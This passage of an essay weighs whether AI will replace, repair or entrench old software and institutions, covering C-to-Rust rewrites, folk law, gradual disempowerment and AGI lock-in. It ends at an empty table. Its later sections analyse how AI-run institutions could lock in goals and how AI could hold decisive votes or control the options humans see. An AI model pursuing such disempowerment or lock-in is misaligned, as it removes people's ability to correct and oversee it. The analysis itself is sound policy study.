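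Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for delay in the later stages. Mistakes in the real world can have serious consequences, so developers can't let an AI learn to drive the way it learns chess, by playing itself millions of times. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. Much of the knowledge in organisations is also unwritten, so an AI may have to learn each workplace separately. And people need time to reorganise their work, which took factory owners decades after electricity arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

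Some of their evidence is out of date. They judged in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, but at the leading AI companies it no longer is. This weakens their case about innovation, because building an application is much quicker if AI can do the programming. It weakens their case about adoption less, because better programming can't make a legislature repeal a rule or a hospital trust a new tool.

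In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results someone can check, where it is improving fastest, and on open-ended ones. Like the replacement camp, they think existing institutions aren't good enough, but they call for reforming them and doubt that better AI will replace them.

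*AI as Social Technology*, another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, is more hostile to forecasts of replacement. It mocks writers who treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, as "an alkahest that will dissolve the dross and cruft of human institutions". An alkahest is the universal solvent that alchemists hoped to find. As an example, the essay cites a report that Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called AI a "giant acid vat" that is dissolving society's institutions, and expects AI to act "as governments".

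The essay itself argues that markets and bureaucracies are already a kind of information technology. They reduce a complicated society to prices, categories and statistics that people can work with, and lose a lot of detail. AI does something similar with text and data, so it will mix with the older systems and bring its own blind spots.

A central disagreement is about what bureaucracies do. The essay follows Herbert Simon, who studied both organisations and early AI, in arguing that officials at every level have to choose between goals that have no common unit. In the 1930s, for example, the US Work Projects Administration had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving immediate help to people without jobs. A more powerful optimiser can't settle that choice, because somebody first has to decide how much each goal matters. The essay criticises Bullock and colleagues for coming close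 to the opposite view, that bureaucracies mostly pass orders down from the top and garble them on the way, when they imagine a single AGI system completing all of a bureaucracy's tasks. If that view is right, replacing officials with obedient AI agents would be a large improvement.

This argument convinces me that political choices will remain, but not that today's agencies have to make them. Human officials have no objective method for such choices either, and an AI might make them more consistently or explain them better.

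The essay is stronger on incentives. Chinese leaders have long judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, so the officials manipulate the statistics. If the leaders asked a language model for reports on those officials instead, the officials could write the documents that the model reads. Better AI might catch more of the cheating, but the officials would also have AI and would still want to be promoted.

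The essay also warns against acting too early on a forecast that AI will replace existing systems. Shortly after the 2024 US election, one of its authors asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. People who dismantle an old system because they expect AI to replace it need to be right about the date as well as the technology.

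### Hanson on entrenchment

The economist Robin Hanson goes further than most of these writers, arguing in the Overcoming Bias post *Entrenchit Happens* that today's styles of software could dominate far into the future. When a design suits a stable problem well enough, he says, people build more and more on top of it, until starting again is too much trouble. His examples include the DNA code, the axioms of mathematics and the features that most legal systems share, all of which have a vast number of alternatives that hardly anyone explores. People replace small systems all the time, but they much more rarely replace a whole set of interlocking, worldwide practices.

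The post is an argument by analogy, and the analogies vary in quality. Evolution can't plan a better genetic code, whereas engineers can try to plan a better operating system. A commenter on Overcoming Bias also objected that mathematicians can interpret one set of axioms inside another, so results in one system carry over to the other. This gives mathematics nearly perfect gateways between systems. If AI made translation between software systems as easy and reliable, the choice of system would matter less.

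Another reader asked whether AI might shorten the life of old systems. Such systems survive partly because new designs are expensive, planners don't look far enough ahead, and people are attached to what they know. An economy run mostly by AI might change all three. In a reply elsewhere on Overcoming Bias, a commenter accepted part of this, writing that greater intelligence makes it easier, but not easy, to leave a design that is good but not the best, and that entrenchment would continue even under superintelligence.

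Neither side offered evidence, and little exists yet. One small point in Hanson's favour is that AI coding agents do much of their work through the Unix command line, which dates from around 1970. They use it because existing tools run there and because the models learned from decades of text about it.

### Whether the theory still holds when AI does the work

All of this theory is based on changes that human organisations made, the only kind available to study. Sovacool and colleagues also note that research on large technical systems may pay too much attention to successful systems and too little to conflict and failure. Forecasters therefore can't simply extend the old growth curves to AI, and would do better to ask which causes of inertia come from human limits.

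Existing systems are hard to replace partly because people have to be retrained. Edwards and colleagues put the time it takes to learn QWERTY at around 100 hours, and each person in a retrained workforce has to put in those hours. An AI agent can read a new manual in seconds, and a thousand copies of the agent can use the same notes. Organisations that do most of their work with AI should find it much easier to change tools, at least where people don't have to operate them too.

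Building replacements is also becoming easier. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes AI agents that plan, write and test software, then use the results to decide what to do next. After automating other industries, software is now automating its own production. But Schieferdecker expects new path dependence, in which earlier choices again limit later ones or make them more expensive. Companies that build everything with AI will depend on whoever controls the models, data and computing power.

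Coordination is harder to judge. In the worked example, 1,000 people are stuck because none of them can count on the others. AI agents could offer each user a binding deal to move only if 350 others do, and collect the signatures in minutes. This is Hammond's argument about transaction costs, and it might work well here. But the example is easy because everyone gains from the move. In real systems somebody usually loses, such as a supplier with a contract or a local authority that wants to keep its powers. Those people can refuse the deal or use AI to fight it.

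Some obstacles have little to do with intelligence. Edwards and colleagues describe scientists who never recorded how they had collected their data. Other researchers often found that making sense of such data took more work than repeating the experiment. A very capable AI could try many interpretations, but it can't reliably recover a fact that nobody wrote down and no other record implies. It might have to repeat the experiment or ask those involved while they are still around. Similarly, an AI could draft a better statute overnight, but it would still need a legislature to pass it, unless people had also given the AI the power to pass laws.

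So the theory should become much weaker where delays come from learning and labour, but less so where they come from missing information, conflicting interests or legal authority. Delays caused by physical equipment are somewhere in between, depending on how quickly robots become good at construction.

AI can also become an installed base itself. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) applies Star and Ruhleder's ideas to AI platforms and publicly funded computing centres. Herrera argues that a system becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, need access to it to take part and can't replace it without serious disruption. The argument is conceptual rather than empirical, but it matters for safety. If thousands of companies connect their agents to old databases through the same hastily designed permission system, that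 system may become as hard to remove as the databases.

Finally, AI could prolong the life of an old system by improving it. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post noted that the more an entrenched system can adapt, the less reason anyone has to switch. If AI could fix the bugs in California's COBOL code and answer questions about it, the state would have a weaker case for spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a replacement.

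## The case that AI will repair old software and rules

People who favour repair would consider it a success if AI made California's mainframe good enough to keep. They think old systems stay flawed mostly because too few people have the time and skill to fix them, and that AI can supply both. Nobody would then have to persuade thousands of users to switch systems at the same time, because the one they already use would improve.

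The fullest version of this argument is *The Great Refactor* (2025), an essay by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. It is about open-source libraries, shared code that anyone can build into their own software. Thousands of companies may depend on a library that a few volunteers look after. For example, Bradley and Sastry note that Dnsmasq, which runs in home routers and Android phones, had one main maintainer in 2017, when flaws were found that let attackers run their own code on some devices. Each company would benefit from safer libraries, but none has much reason to pay for improvements that every other company would get for free.

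Bradley and Sastry propose a non-profit that would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of this code before 2030, for about $100 million. Most of the code is in C and C++, and the new version would be in Rust, a newer programming language that prevents a common type of security flaw.

### Memory safety

C dates from the 1970s and leaves programmers to keep track of memory themselves. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives an example. A program sets aside space for an eight-character password and also records in memory whether the password was correct. If someone types a much longer password, C copies all of it anyway, and the extra characters can overwrite that record. The program then reads the record as a "yes" and lets the person in.

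The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. OpenSSL accepted the sender's figure for the length of a message without checking it, so an attacker could send a short message, claim it was long, and get back whatever was next in memory, which might include secret keys.

A patch adds the missing check in one place, but a large program may copy data in thousands of places, and maintainers have to find each faulty one before an attacker does. Rust tracks the length of each list and stops the program if it tries to go past the end. Its compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program, also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Translating a library into Rust removes these bugs whether or not anyone has found them, and the same checks apply when people change the code later.

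Programmers can opt out of some of Rust's memory protections by marking code as "unsafe", and a translation into Rust that marks everything unsafe gains almost no safety. In practice, the protections seem to work very well. Google (2025) reported that memory flaws were about 1,000 times rarer per line in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code.

### What the $2 billion estimate assumes

Bradley and Sastry estimate that securing 100 million lines of code would save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs an average of $4.8 million, that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, and that memory errors cause 70% of vulnerabilities.

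The average vulnerability then causes 0.5% × $4.8 million = $24,000 of expected damage, and fixing it costs another $3,000, for a total of $27,000. Rust would prevent 70% of vulnerabilities, so it would save an average of $18,900 per vulnerability.

Bradley and Sastry don't state how many vulnerabilities they expect the code to contain, but $2 billion divided by $18,900 is about 106,000, or roughly one per 1,000 lines. The table starts from exactly one per 1,000 and changes the assumptions.

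| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | Share exploited | Share due to memory | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 70% | $1.89 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 70% | $189 million |
| 1 | 0.05% | 70% | $378 million |
| 1 | 0.5% | 17.3% | $467 million |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 70% | $38 million |

The project would still cover its $100 million cost if either the density or the exploitation rate were ten times too high, but not if both were.

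One vulnerability per 1,000 lines is plausible for some code. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports a higher historical density in many of Android's C and C++ components, including those that handle media. But old code tends to get safer as people find its bugs. The security company ThreatDown, summarising later research by Google, reports that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. A library that had one flaw per 1,000 lines when it was new may have far fewer now, and a rewrite can only remove the ones that are left. The rewrite may also introduce other kinds of bugs.

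The 70% share also varies a lot. The 17.3% in the table comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer reported in November that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far that year, and that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of them (Stenberg, 2026, *Actual curl rewrites in rust*). But curl has unusually active maintainers, and Bradley and Sastry want to start with neglected libraries, which may have more memory errors left.

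Other considerations suggest the estimate is too low. Attackers can use one flaw against many victims, and Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that cleaning up after Heartbleed cost at least $500 million. Preventing one more flaw like that would pay for the project five times over. AI may also help attackers exploit far more than 0.5% of vulnerabilities. But defenders can use the same AI to find and patch flaws, which makes rewriting less necessary. The $2 billion figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

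### The labour that stays scarce

The budget is about $1 per line, while Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 per line.

Bradley and Sastry set aside only $1 million a year for AI, and recent projects suggest this is realistic. According to Stenberg, the makers of one AI rewrite of curl say they spent $8,600 on 185,000 lines, or about 5 cents per line. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Intel researchers Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) translated 112,000 lines of another program for about 2 cents per line, although the result crashed in use until people spent eight hours helping an AI agent repair it. At those prices, the AI would cost $2 million to $5 million for 100 million lines.

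Most of the rest of the budget pays for people, including 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations. Over five years, each would have to approve about 6,000 lines every working day, far more than anyone can read carefully. AI has made the new code very cheap to write, but people who can judge whether it is right are still scarce. Bradley and Sastry expect human review to be the main bottleneck, and want automated checks to do most of the validation before experts look at the result.

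### What has happened since

The Great Refactor still needs money and staff. IFP includes it among projects that "need people to build them". *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software*, daily.dev's summary of a magazine article about the proposal, lists securing the $100 million among the main challenges.

The US government is funding research on the same problem through TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme that Wallach manages at the defence research agency DARPA. DARPA's *TRACTOR* page gives the goal as automatic translation that matches the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer. Six teams began work in June 2025. Barrett-Wilt reports in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that one of them, a group of four universities, received $5 million. Many of the teams combine AI with older methods of analysing programs, partly to catch the AI's mistakes.

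Early this year, Wallach said it was too soon to call any team a winner. The tests have since become harder. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues describe the latest test, which includes a program of around 100,000 lines, in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026). They call full automation an aspiration and think human judgement remains essential.

Other people have started rewriting software without waiting for either project. A memory-safe version of sudo, the command that gives a Linux user administrator powers, became the default in the Ubuntu operating system in late 2025, according to Prossimo's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026). Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents moved 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days. Google has used AI to rewrite a C library that reads GIF images. The new version runs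 as fast as the old one, but AI translations still need human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

Cheap translation has arrived sooner than the organisation that was supposed to choose the libraries, check the results and get people to use them.

### Doubts about adoption

Bradley and Sastry accept that attackers will move to other weaknesses, including tricking people into giving them access. Ubuntu's Rust tools, for example, have drawn 44 security advisories, none of them for memory bugs, according to Botmonster Tech. The absence of memory bugs is a good result for Rust, but "memory-safe" software can still have plenty of other security holes.

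A safer library also protects nobody until organisations install it. Operators of critical infrastructure often run outdated software because they fear disrupting systems that work. Bradley and Sastry suggest changing government purchasing rules to favour memory-safe products, which would help with new purchases more than with equipment already installed.

Another difficulty is that many maintainers don't know Rust. The proposal includes $2 million a year in grants for them, plus AI tools and documentation. Stenberg has a more basic objection. He argues that writing code once was never the hard part, and that curl depends on a community that keeps improving it. During the roughly three weeks AI agents took to rewrite curl, its developers fixed more than 200 bugs, and the new version has none of those fixes.

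AI could also copy curl's fixes into a rewritten version. Stenberg agrees that the rewriters could convert curl's changes as they appear, since there are only about 11 a day. But the rewrite would still depend on curl's maintainers to decide what to change. AI might eventually do that work as well, though users would need a reason to trust it. The argument for rewriting is stronger for an abandoned library, because it has no active community to compete with and even an imperfect AI maintainer may be better than none.

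### Repairing rules

Jennifer Pahlka makes a similar argument about government, where the scarce labour is reading the rules. In an interview with UX Magazine, she said that many people at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, want to get rid of its fax machines but believe a law forbids it. Pahlka doubts that such a law exists. She suspects that a memo or regulation from around the 1980s required a "highly secure" way of sending information, somebody decided this meant fax, and staff came to treat that decision as law. She calls this "folk law".

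A lawyer might take a long time to trace the rule, and might advise keeping the machines if no rule explicitly allows removing them. A language model can search huge numbers of documents quickly, so an ordinary civil servant could use one to find the original wording and show that it was flexible. Pahlka hopes AI can untangle many such layers of guidance, which build up as each level of an organisation interprets a rule more strictly than the level above.

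Folk law should be the easiest rule to repair, because no legislature has to repeal it. Pahlka also tells of an official who kept making carbon copies because another agency supposedly required them. Staff at the other agency hated getting them and thought the first agency insisted on sending them. Pahlka's colleague Marina Nitze uncovered the misunderstanding by asking both agencies.

Real laws take more work to repair. In 2025, San Francisco's city attorney used an AI tool from Stanford University to search the city's laws for passages that require officials to write reports. It found several hundred. Lawyers and city departments reviewed them to judge which reports were still useful, and the city attorney proposed abolishing or merging about a third. Elected supervisors had to approve the changes.

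The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had built an AI tool to identify federal regulations that the law no longer required, and hoped to eliminate about half of some 200,000. The housing department had used it on more than 1,000 sections of regulations in under two weeks, and an employee there said it had made several errors. Whether a statute requires a regulation is a legal judgement that people often dispute, and a mistake could remove a protection that somebody relies on. Making that judgement is a larger role for AI than finding every mention of a report, and the results are much harder to check.

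These are early examples, and Pahlka says governments aren't yet using AI much even to improve the current system.

### Who decides what an old system was meant to do

Anyone repairing a program or a rule has to know which of its features are mistakes. Wallach illustrates the problem with a C program that greets the user by name and may crash if nobody supplies one. A translator could keep the crash or print a greeting with no name. The original programmer probably never considered the missing name, and for many old systems the code is the only specification.

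The TRACTOR tests generally require a translation to do whatever the compiled C program does. Okhravi and colleagues admit that the best way to handle C's undefined cases is unclear, but they think the most dangerous option is for a translator to change a program's behaviour without involving the developer. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026), which announces a research project funded by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, asks how a translator can distinguish its own mistakes from ambiguities in the original program.

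Copying the old behaviour is a sensible default for security work, but it preserves every flaw that isn't a memory error. A perfect translation of California's benefits system would still reject addresses that are too long for the database, and employees would still have to shorten them by hand. Lengthening the address field would fix this, but it could break any other program that expects the old length. An AI could search for those programs and propose changes to them, but someone responsible for the system would have to accept the risk. A large system may require thousands of such choices, and if nobody has time to review them, the AI's choices will stand.

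With rules, the people in charge may disagree about whether something is a flaw. Pahlka told UX Magazine that some benefit programmes ration by friction, meaning that many people qualify but fail to get through the paperwork. She thinks this is expensive and tends to exclude the people who most need help. Her example is the requirement that some people on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, keep proving that they are working or looking for work.

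An AI asked to simplify the programme might treat that paperwork as a defect, but some of the legislators who voted for it may have wanted fewer people to enrol. Pahlka would prefer politicians to say openly what they can afford and set the eligibility limits to match. Politicians might have to do so if AI made the paperwork easy for everyone.

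## The case that AI will entrench flawed institutions

A government that rations benefits through paperwork could use AI to make the forms easy, or to check every form more strictly than any clerk has time to. The second use would leave the old rules in place and exclude more people. Those who expect AI to entrench flawed institutions think such uses will be common, because whoever runs an institution also decides what its AI is for. Some also argue that institutions treat people tolerably well partly because they need those people, and that AI could end that need.

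### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known version of this argument. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit as AI takes over the work, even if no AI plots against anyone. Most stories about AI taking over involve a sudden seizure of power instead.

The argument starts from the claim that today's economies and governments serve human interests fairly well, but aren't guaranteed to. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. People also influence them without planning to, because institutions depend on human labour and thought and so have to keep enough people fed, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

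If AI does the work, people have less influence as consumers, because without wages they have less to spend, and as voters, because they have less to bargain with when the economy doesn't need them. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI may also pursue that reward more effectively than people did. Failures in one system then make the others worse, and people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

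A state needs officials to process claims and soldiers to follow orders, and either can refuse. Its taxes come mostly from people's work, so it gains when they are healthy and skilled. It also needs some consent, since people who strike or riot are expensive to govern. AI could do the officials' work, AI companies could pay most of the taxes, and automated police could put down a revolt without hesitating. Parliament and the courts might keep meeting throughout, but they would have less reason to serve the public. Hammond, by contrast, expects private rivals to take over much of what governments do.

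The closest evidence comes from rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI models, argues that such states have little incentive to look after their people, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which gives its citizens free healthcare and education but no way to vote out the king. The Saudi case is still relevant because it shows that people can live comfortably and still have very little political influence.

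Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that a state's independence from taxpayers does the most damage where institutions were already weak. But Norway still needs Norwegian teachers, officials and soldiers, and advanced AI could remove the need for them too, so no rentier state fully tests the argument.

### How the economy, culture and politics reinforce each other

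Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and the resulting rules may let them automate further. They can also pay for AI-made entertainment, news and companions, which influence what people want and whom they trust. People who have grown used to AI making decisions may then vote to let it make more.

So far, each system has been able to correct the others. For example, governments banned child labour when factory owners would not, and campaigners have repeatedly forced governments to change course. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken all these checks at once. They also warn that a remedy can shift the burden from one system to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people no longer depend on employers but depend completely on the government, so losing control of it would be much more dangerous. The tax that *Position* proposes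 has this problem, although its proponents are probably right that people should secure such a tax while governments still need them.

A similar loop could run inside a single agency. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that bypass human judgement because they see it as slow and expensive. Their staff then get less practice and their judgement worsens, which makes bypassing it seem more sensible. In the end people keep their votes and official titles but can no longer contest decisions. The argument is conceptual, and the speed of the loop would depend on how quickly people lose skills and whether anyone pays to maintain them.

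This argument assumes that institutions work fairly well today. The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that it relies on institutions already being aligned enough to keep corrective feedback working, and questions whether a society that already struggles to agree on facts could even recognise the problem. Inherited flaws therefore matter a great deal. An agency that already ignores complaints has less responsiveness to lose, but people also have fewer ways to stop it getting worse.

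### Stronger surveillance, weaker legitimacy

Bullock and colleagues explain the danger using a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally powerful. AI could push a country out of the corridor by tipping the balance toward either one.

Governments can only regulate what they can measure. Today, police mostly look through camera footage after someone reports a crime, but AI could watch every camera all the time. This would allow what Bullock and colleagues call "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes even tiny offences it used to ignore. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, although human drivers regularly do the same and are rarely punished.

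Many laws are tolerable only because officials apply them with discretion. Perfect enforcement could entrench the exact wording of such laws, including the bad parts. Bullock and colleagues also see a hopeful possibility that strict enforcement would expose outdated laws and force legislators to rewrite them. I expect whether legislators act to depend on who gets hurt. Millions of angry drivers could probably get a traffic law changed, but people wrongly refused a small benefit have much less political power.

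AI could also weaken the consent that states need. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, which increased pressure for democracy. Democratic states responded to industrial mass movements with social security and formal collective bargaining. If factories and offices need few workers, that source of pressure may disappear.

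Conversely, the state could lose legitimacy if, as Hammond expects, the private sector adopts AI faster than the government does. For example, people might use AI to hide their finances. Governments may also fail to act on their own AI's findings. In one field evaluation that Bullock and colleagues describe, a model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

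These two dangers could occur together. A government might watch everybody and still be unable to pay benefits on time, leaving people more afraid and less trusting of it.

### How long an AI-run institution could last

Bad governments have usually ended eventually because invaders defeated them, their leaders died, their officials lost faith or their soldiers changed sides. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could remove most of these causes. The essay uses "lock-in" more broadly than economists do, calling an important feature of the future locked in once it has far fewer likely outcomes.

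Institutions have always had trouble preserving their founders' intentions. People can read the Bible, but they can't ask its writers about technologies that didn't exist when it was written. An institution run by AGI could store an entire artificial mind that had studied the founders' wishes and consult it about new cases.

Digital records also allow error correction. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of flipping by accident. If you keep three copies and trust the majority, the result is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, it is wrong about 0.001% of the time. Adding more copies soon makes accidental errors negligible, and storing them in different places protects the record from fires and earthquakes.

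Perfect storage doesn't stop an AI's values from changing as it learns. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests testing each system in simulations, often resetting it to a version that passed, and having other AIs supervise any system that needs a long memory. Several copies with slightly different experiences could also vote on difficult decisions. Voting would remove random drift, but it wouldn't help if the same experience pushed every copy in the same direction. The most cautious institution could avoid unfamiliar ideas altogether, but this would halt progress in philosophy and perhaps technology.

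These methods protect the original instructions, whether or not they were good. An institution that copied a cruel or mistaken rule perfectly would be worse than one that gradually lost it. Human turnover makes institutions unreliable, but it is also one of the ways they improve.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues mainly that very long-lasting institutions are feasible, and says much less about how likely they are. It assumes that developers can make AGI reliably pursue the intended goals, and warns that misaligned AI might end up ruling if they can't. It argues that an institution with uncontested economic and military power, for example one that most of the world's powers agreed to create, could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. It also suggests that such dominance may not be necessary. The essay considers its arguments about storing information and defending the institution solid,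 but is less certain about keeping AI faithful to its goals.

It also isn't obvious that anyone would want to build an institution that they couldn't later change themselves. But rulers could secure their government for a few decades and extend that later, without ever deciding to lock in the distant future. Some people might also want permanence for good reasons, such as protecting basic rights.

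A benefits agency could do plenty of harm in a much shorter time, and keeping a bad rule for 100 years doesn't require near-perfect error correction. But an ordinary agency has no military dominance to protect it, and a legislature, court or angry public might still change it.

### What resistance could break

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual-disempowerment scenarios leave out public anger. He says they contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence causes more losses, and omit dampening feedback, in which people notice what is happening, change their minds about AI, organise and push back. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt but assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it.

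Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and the rural workers who destroyed threshing machines two decades later. He says resistance to AI has already begun, citing hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 campaign by American screenwriters for rules on AI. He expects AI to spread differently across countries because of Europe's labour protections and China's party control.

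He calls the extreme case a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a threshold at which AI advances beyond human understanding or control. In a social singularity, people expect that threshold and react strongly enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before AI reaches it. If many people believed a forecast of disempowerment, their reaction could then keep it from coming true.

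The criticism matters because reinforcing feedback doesn't always lead to total loss. Suppose people first lose 10% of their influence, and each loss causes another half as large. The losses of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to 20%. If each loss is instead 90% as large as the one before, the total approaches 100%. Resistance might therefore prevent disempowerment just by weakening the feedback, without reversing the trend or stopping AI, though nobody has measured how strong the feedback is.

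Whether resistance works also depends on which link in the argument it attacks, and when.

Strikes and regulation can slow the replacement of human labour. Jedlička notes that the workers under threat are now often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. But a strike loses its power once the employer no longer needs the strikers, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind rivals that don't. I think such resistance is most promising while people are still hard to replace.

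The link to taxes is harder to break. Citizens can demand a share of AI profits, but the money would still come from AI companies. Citizens would also have to secure control over how it is spent.

Consent is the link where conflict matters most. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, models a ruling elite that shares just enough wealth to prevent a revolution. Suppose a country's income is 100, and a successful revolt would give all of it to the people. A revolt has a 40% chance of success and would cost them 10 whether or not it succeeded. Revolting would gain them 40 − 10 = 30 on average, so the elite must leave them at least 30. If automated police cut the chance of success to 15%, the elite would have to leave them only 5.

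No revolution happens in this example, either before or after the police arrive, but the threat of one largely determines how people live. A scenario without open revolt can therefore still contain resistance, which weakens Jedlička's complaint a little. The example also shows how AI could defeat resistance without a visible fight. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) reports a related model in which automation and repression are complements, meaning more of one makes the other more worthwhile.

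*Crisis without Collapse* argues that people can't trust promises the elite make out of fear of revolt, because the threat comes and goes. People need to turn those promises into institutions, such as the right to vote. The paper cites research finding that, between 1820 and 1938, European countries extended the vote when the risk of revolution was higher. With AI, people should therefore win durable rights before they lose their leverage. But if AI permanently removed the threat of revolt, even the right to vote might depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the security forces.

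Resistance also needs people who feel they are losing something. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is hard to notice because culture forms the preferences people would use to judge the change. If AI gradually alters what people want, they may never feel a loss. Jedlička relies partly on reactance, the tendency to fight back against threats to one's freedom. Reactance could be strong against an AI that refuses you a loan, but much weaker against one that you have talked to since childhood and like. Jedlička accepts that some people would become loyal to AI, and expects conflict between them and AI's opponents.

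He also concedes that authorities may suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and that disempowerment might proceed smoothly for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it. So his criticism is a good reason to doubt that a smooth decline is inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect that people would win, since the Luddites lost.

Kulveit and colleagues do not appear to have replied. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) takes a more conditional view that leaves room for resistance. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of regaining it, so dependence on AI alone is not enough.

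*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models how people lose influence. It tracks decisive coalitions, the groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. For example, a board of five officials that decides by majority has ten winning groups of three. If AI agents take two of the seats, only one of those groups is entirely human. If they take a third, the humans can't pass anything without an AI's vote, and the three AIs can pass anything they agree on.

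Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people could lose influence: fewer humans may take part in decisions, AIs may gain decision-making power, or AIs may control which options humans see. Simply counting the seats held by humans and AIs would miss the third. At the end point of their model, one fixed group decides everything. These measures could test claims about gradual disempowerment in real organisations, but they describe who holds power and don't predict whether people will fight to get it back.

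### Entrenchment by design and by neglect

Flawed institutions could become entrenched because somebody fixes the rules, or because nobody can change them any longer.

People who benefit from flawed institutions might use AI to entrench them deliberately. A ruling party might instruct its AI systems to monitor opponents and reject any reform that threatens the party. Subtler methods are possible in a democracy. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who use cheap AI persuasion to shape public opinion. In the model, a single elite tends to divide the public, but competing elites sometimes have an incentive to unite people around their own position, which makes it harder for rivals to win them over later. Opponents of deliberate entrenchment at least know whom to oppose, and courts, elections or a split within the elite might still stop it.

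Neglect can also entrench flawed institutions, without any such plan. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) point out that institutions that don't adapt to AI are still choosing a future, the one their existing laws create by default. They cite a 2024 study in which American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. US law specifically covered the copyright complaints but not the privacy complaints. Legislators had written the copyright law for other purposes, without deciding that copyright deserved more protection than victims' privacy in these cases.

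A legislature can still correct a default like that. A neglected system becomes entrenched when the people with authority to change it no longer understand it, or can't run the service without it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations regularly check whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise they would need to do so. This costs money every year and produces no visible results, which makes it an obvious target for budget cuts.

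One kind can also follow the other. Officials might design an automated system to enforce a rule they believe in. Their successors might dislike the rule but be unable to remove it. California's benefits agency already relied on a few employees who understood its macros. If an AI took over that work and those employees retired, legislators could order a change that nobody in the agency knew how to make or check.

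## How quickly old systems have been replaced or bypassed in the past

Each of the four views includes a guess about how long old systems survive once something better is available. Past cases range from 36 hours to more than a century, so almost any forecast has a precedent. Asking why some changes went so much faster than others is more useful than looking for a precedent.

### Electricity in American factories

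Before electricity, a typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that every shaft turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and that a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883.

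The table shows how slowly motors spread. The figures for motors come from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*. The third column gives them as a share of all the power that drove machinery, using Devine's totals.

| Year | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Share of power for driving machinery | Share of motor capacity running on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
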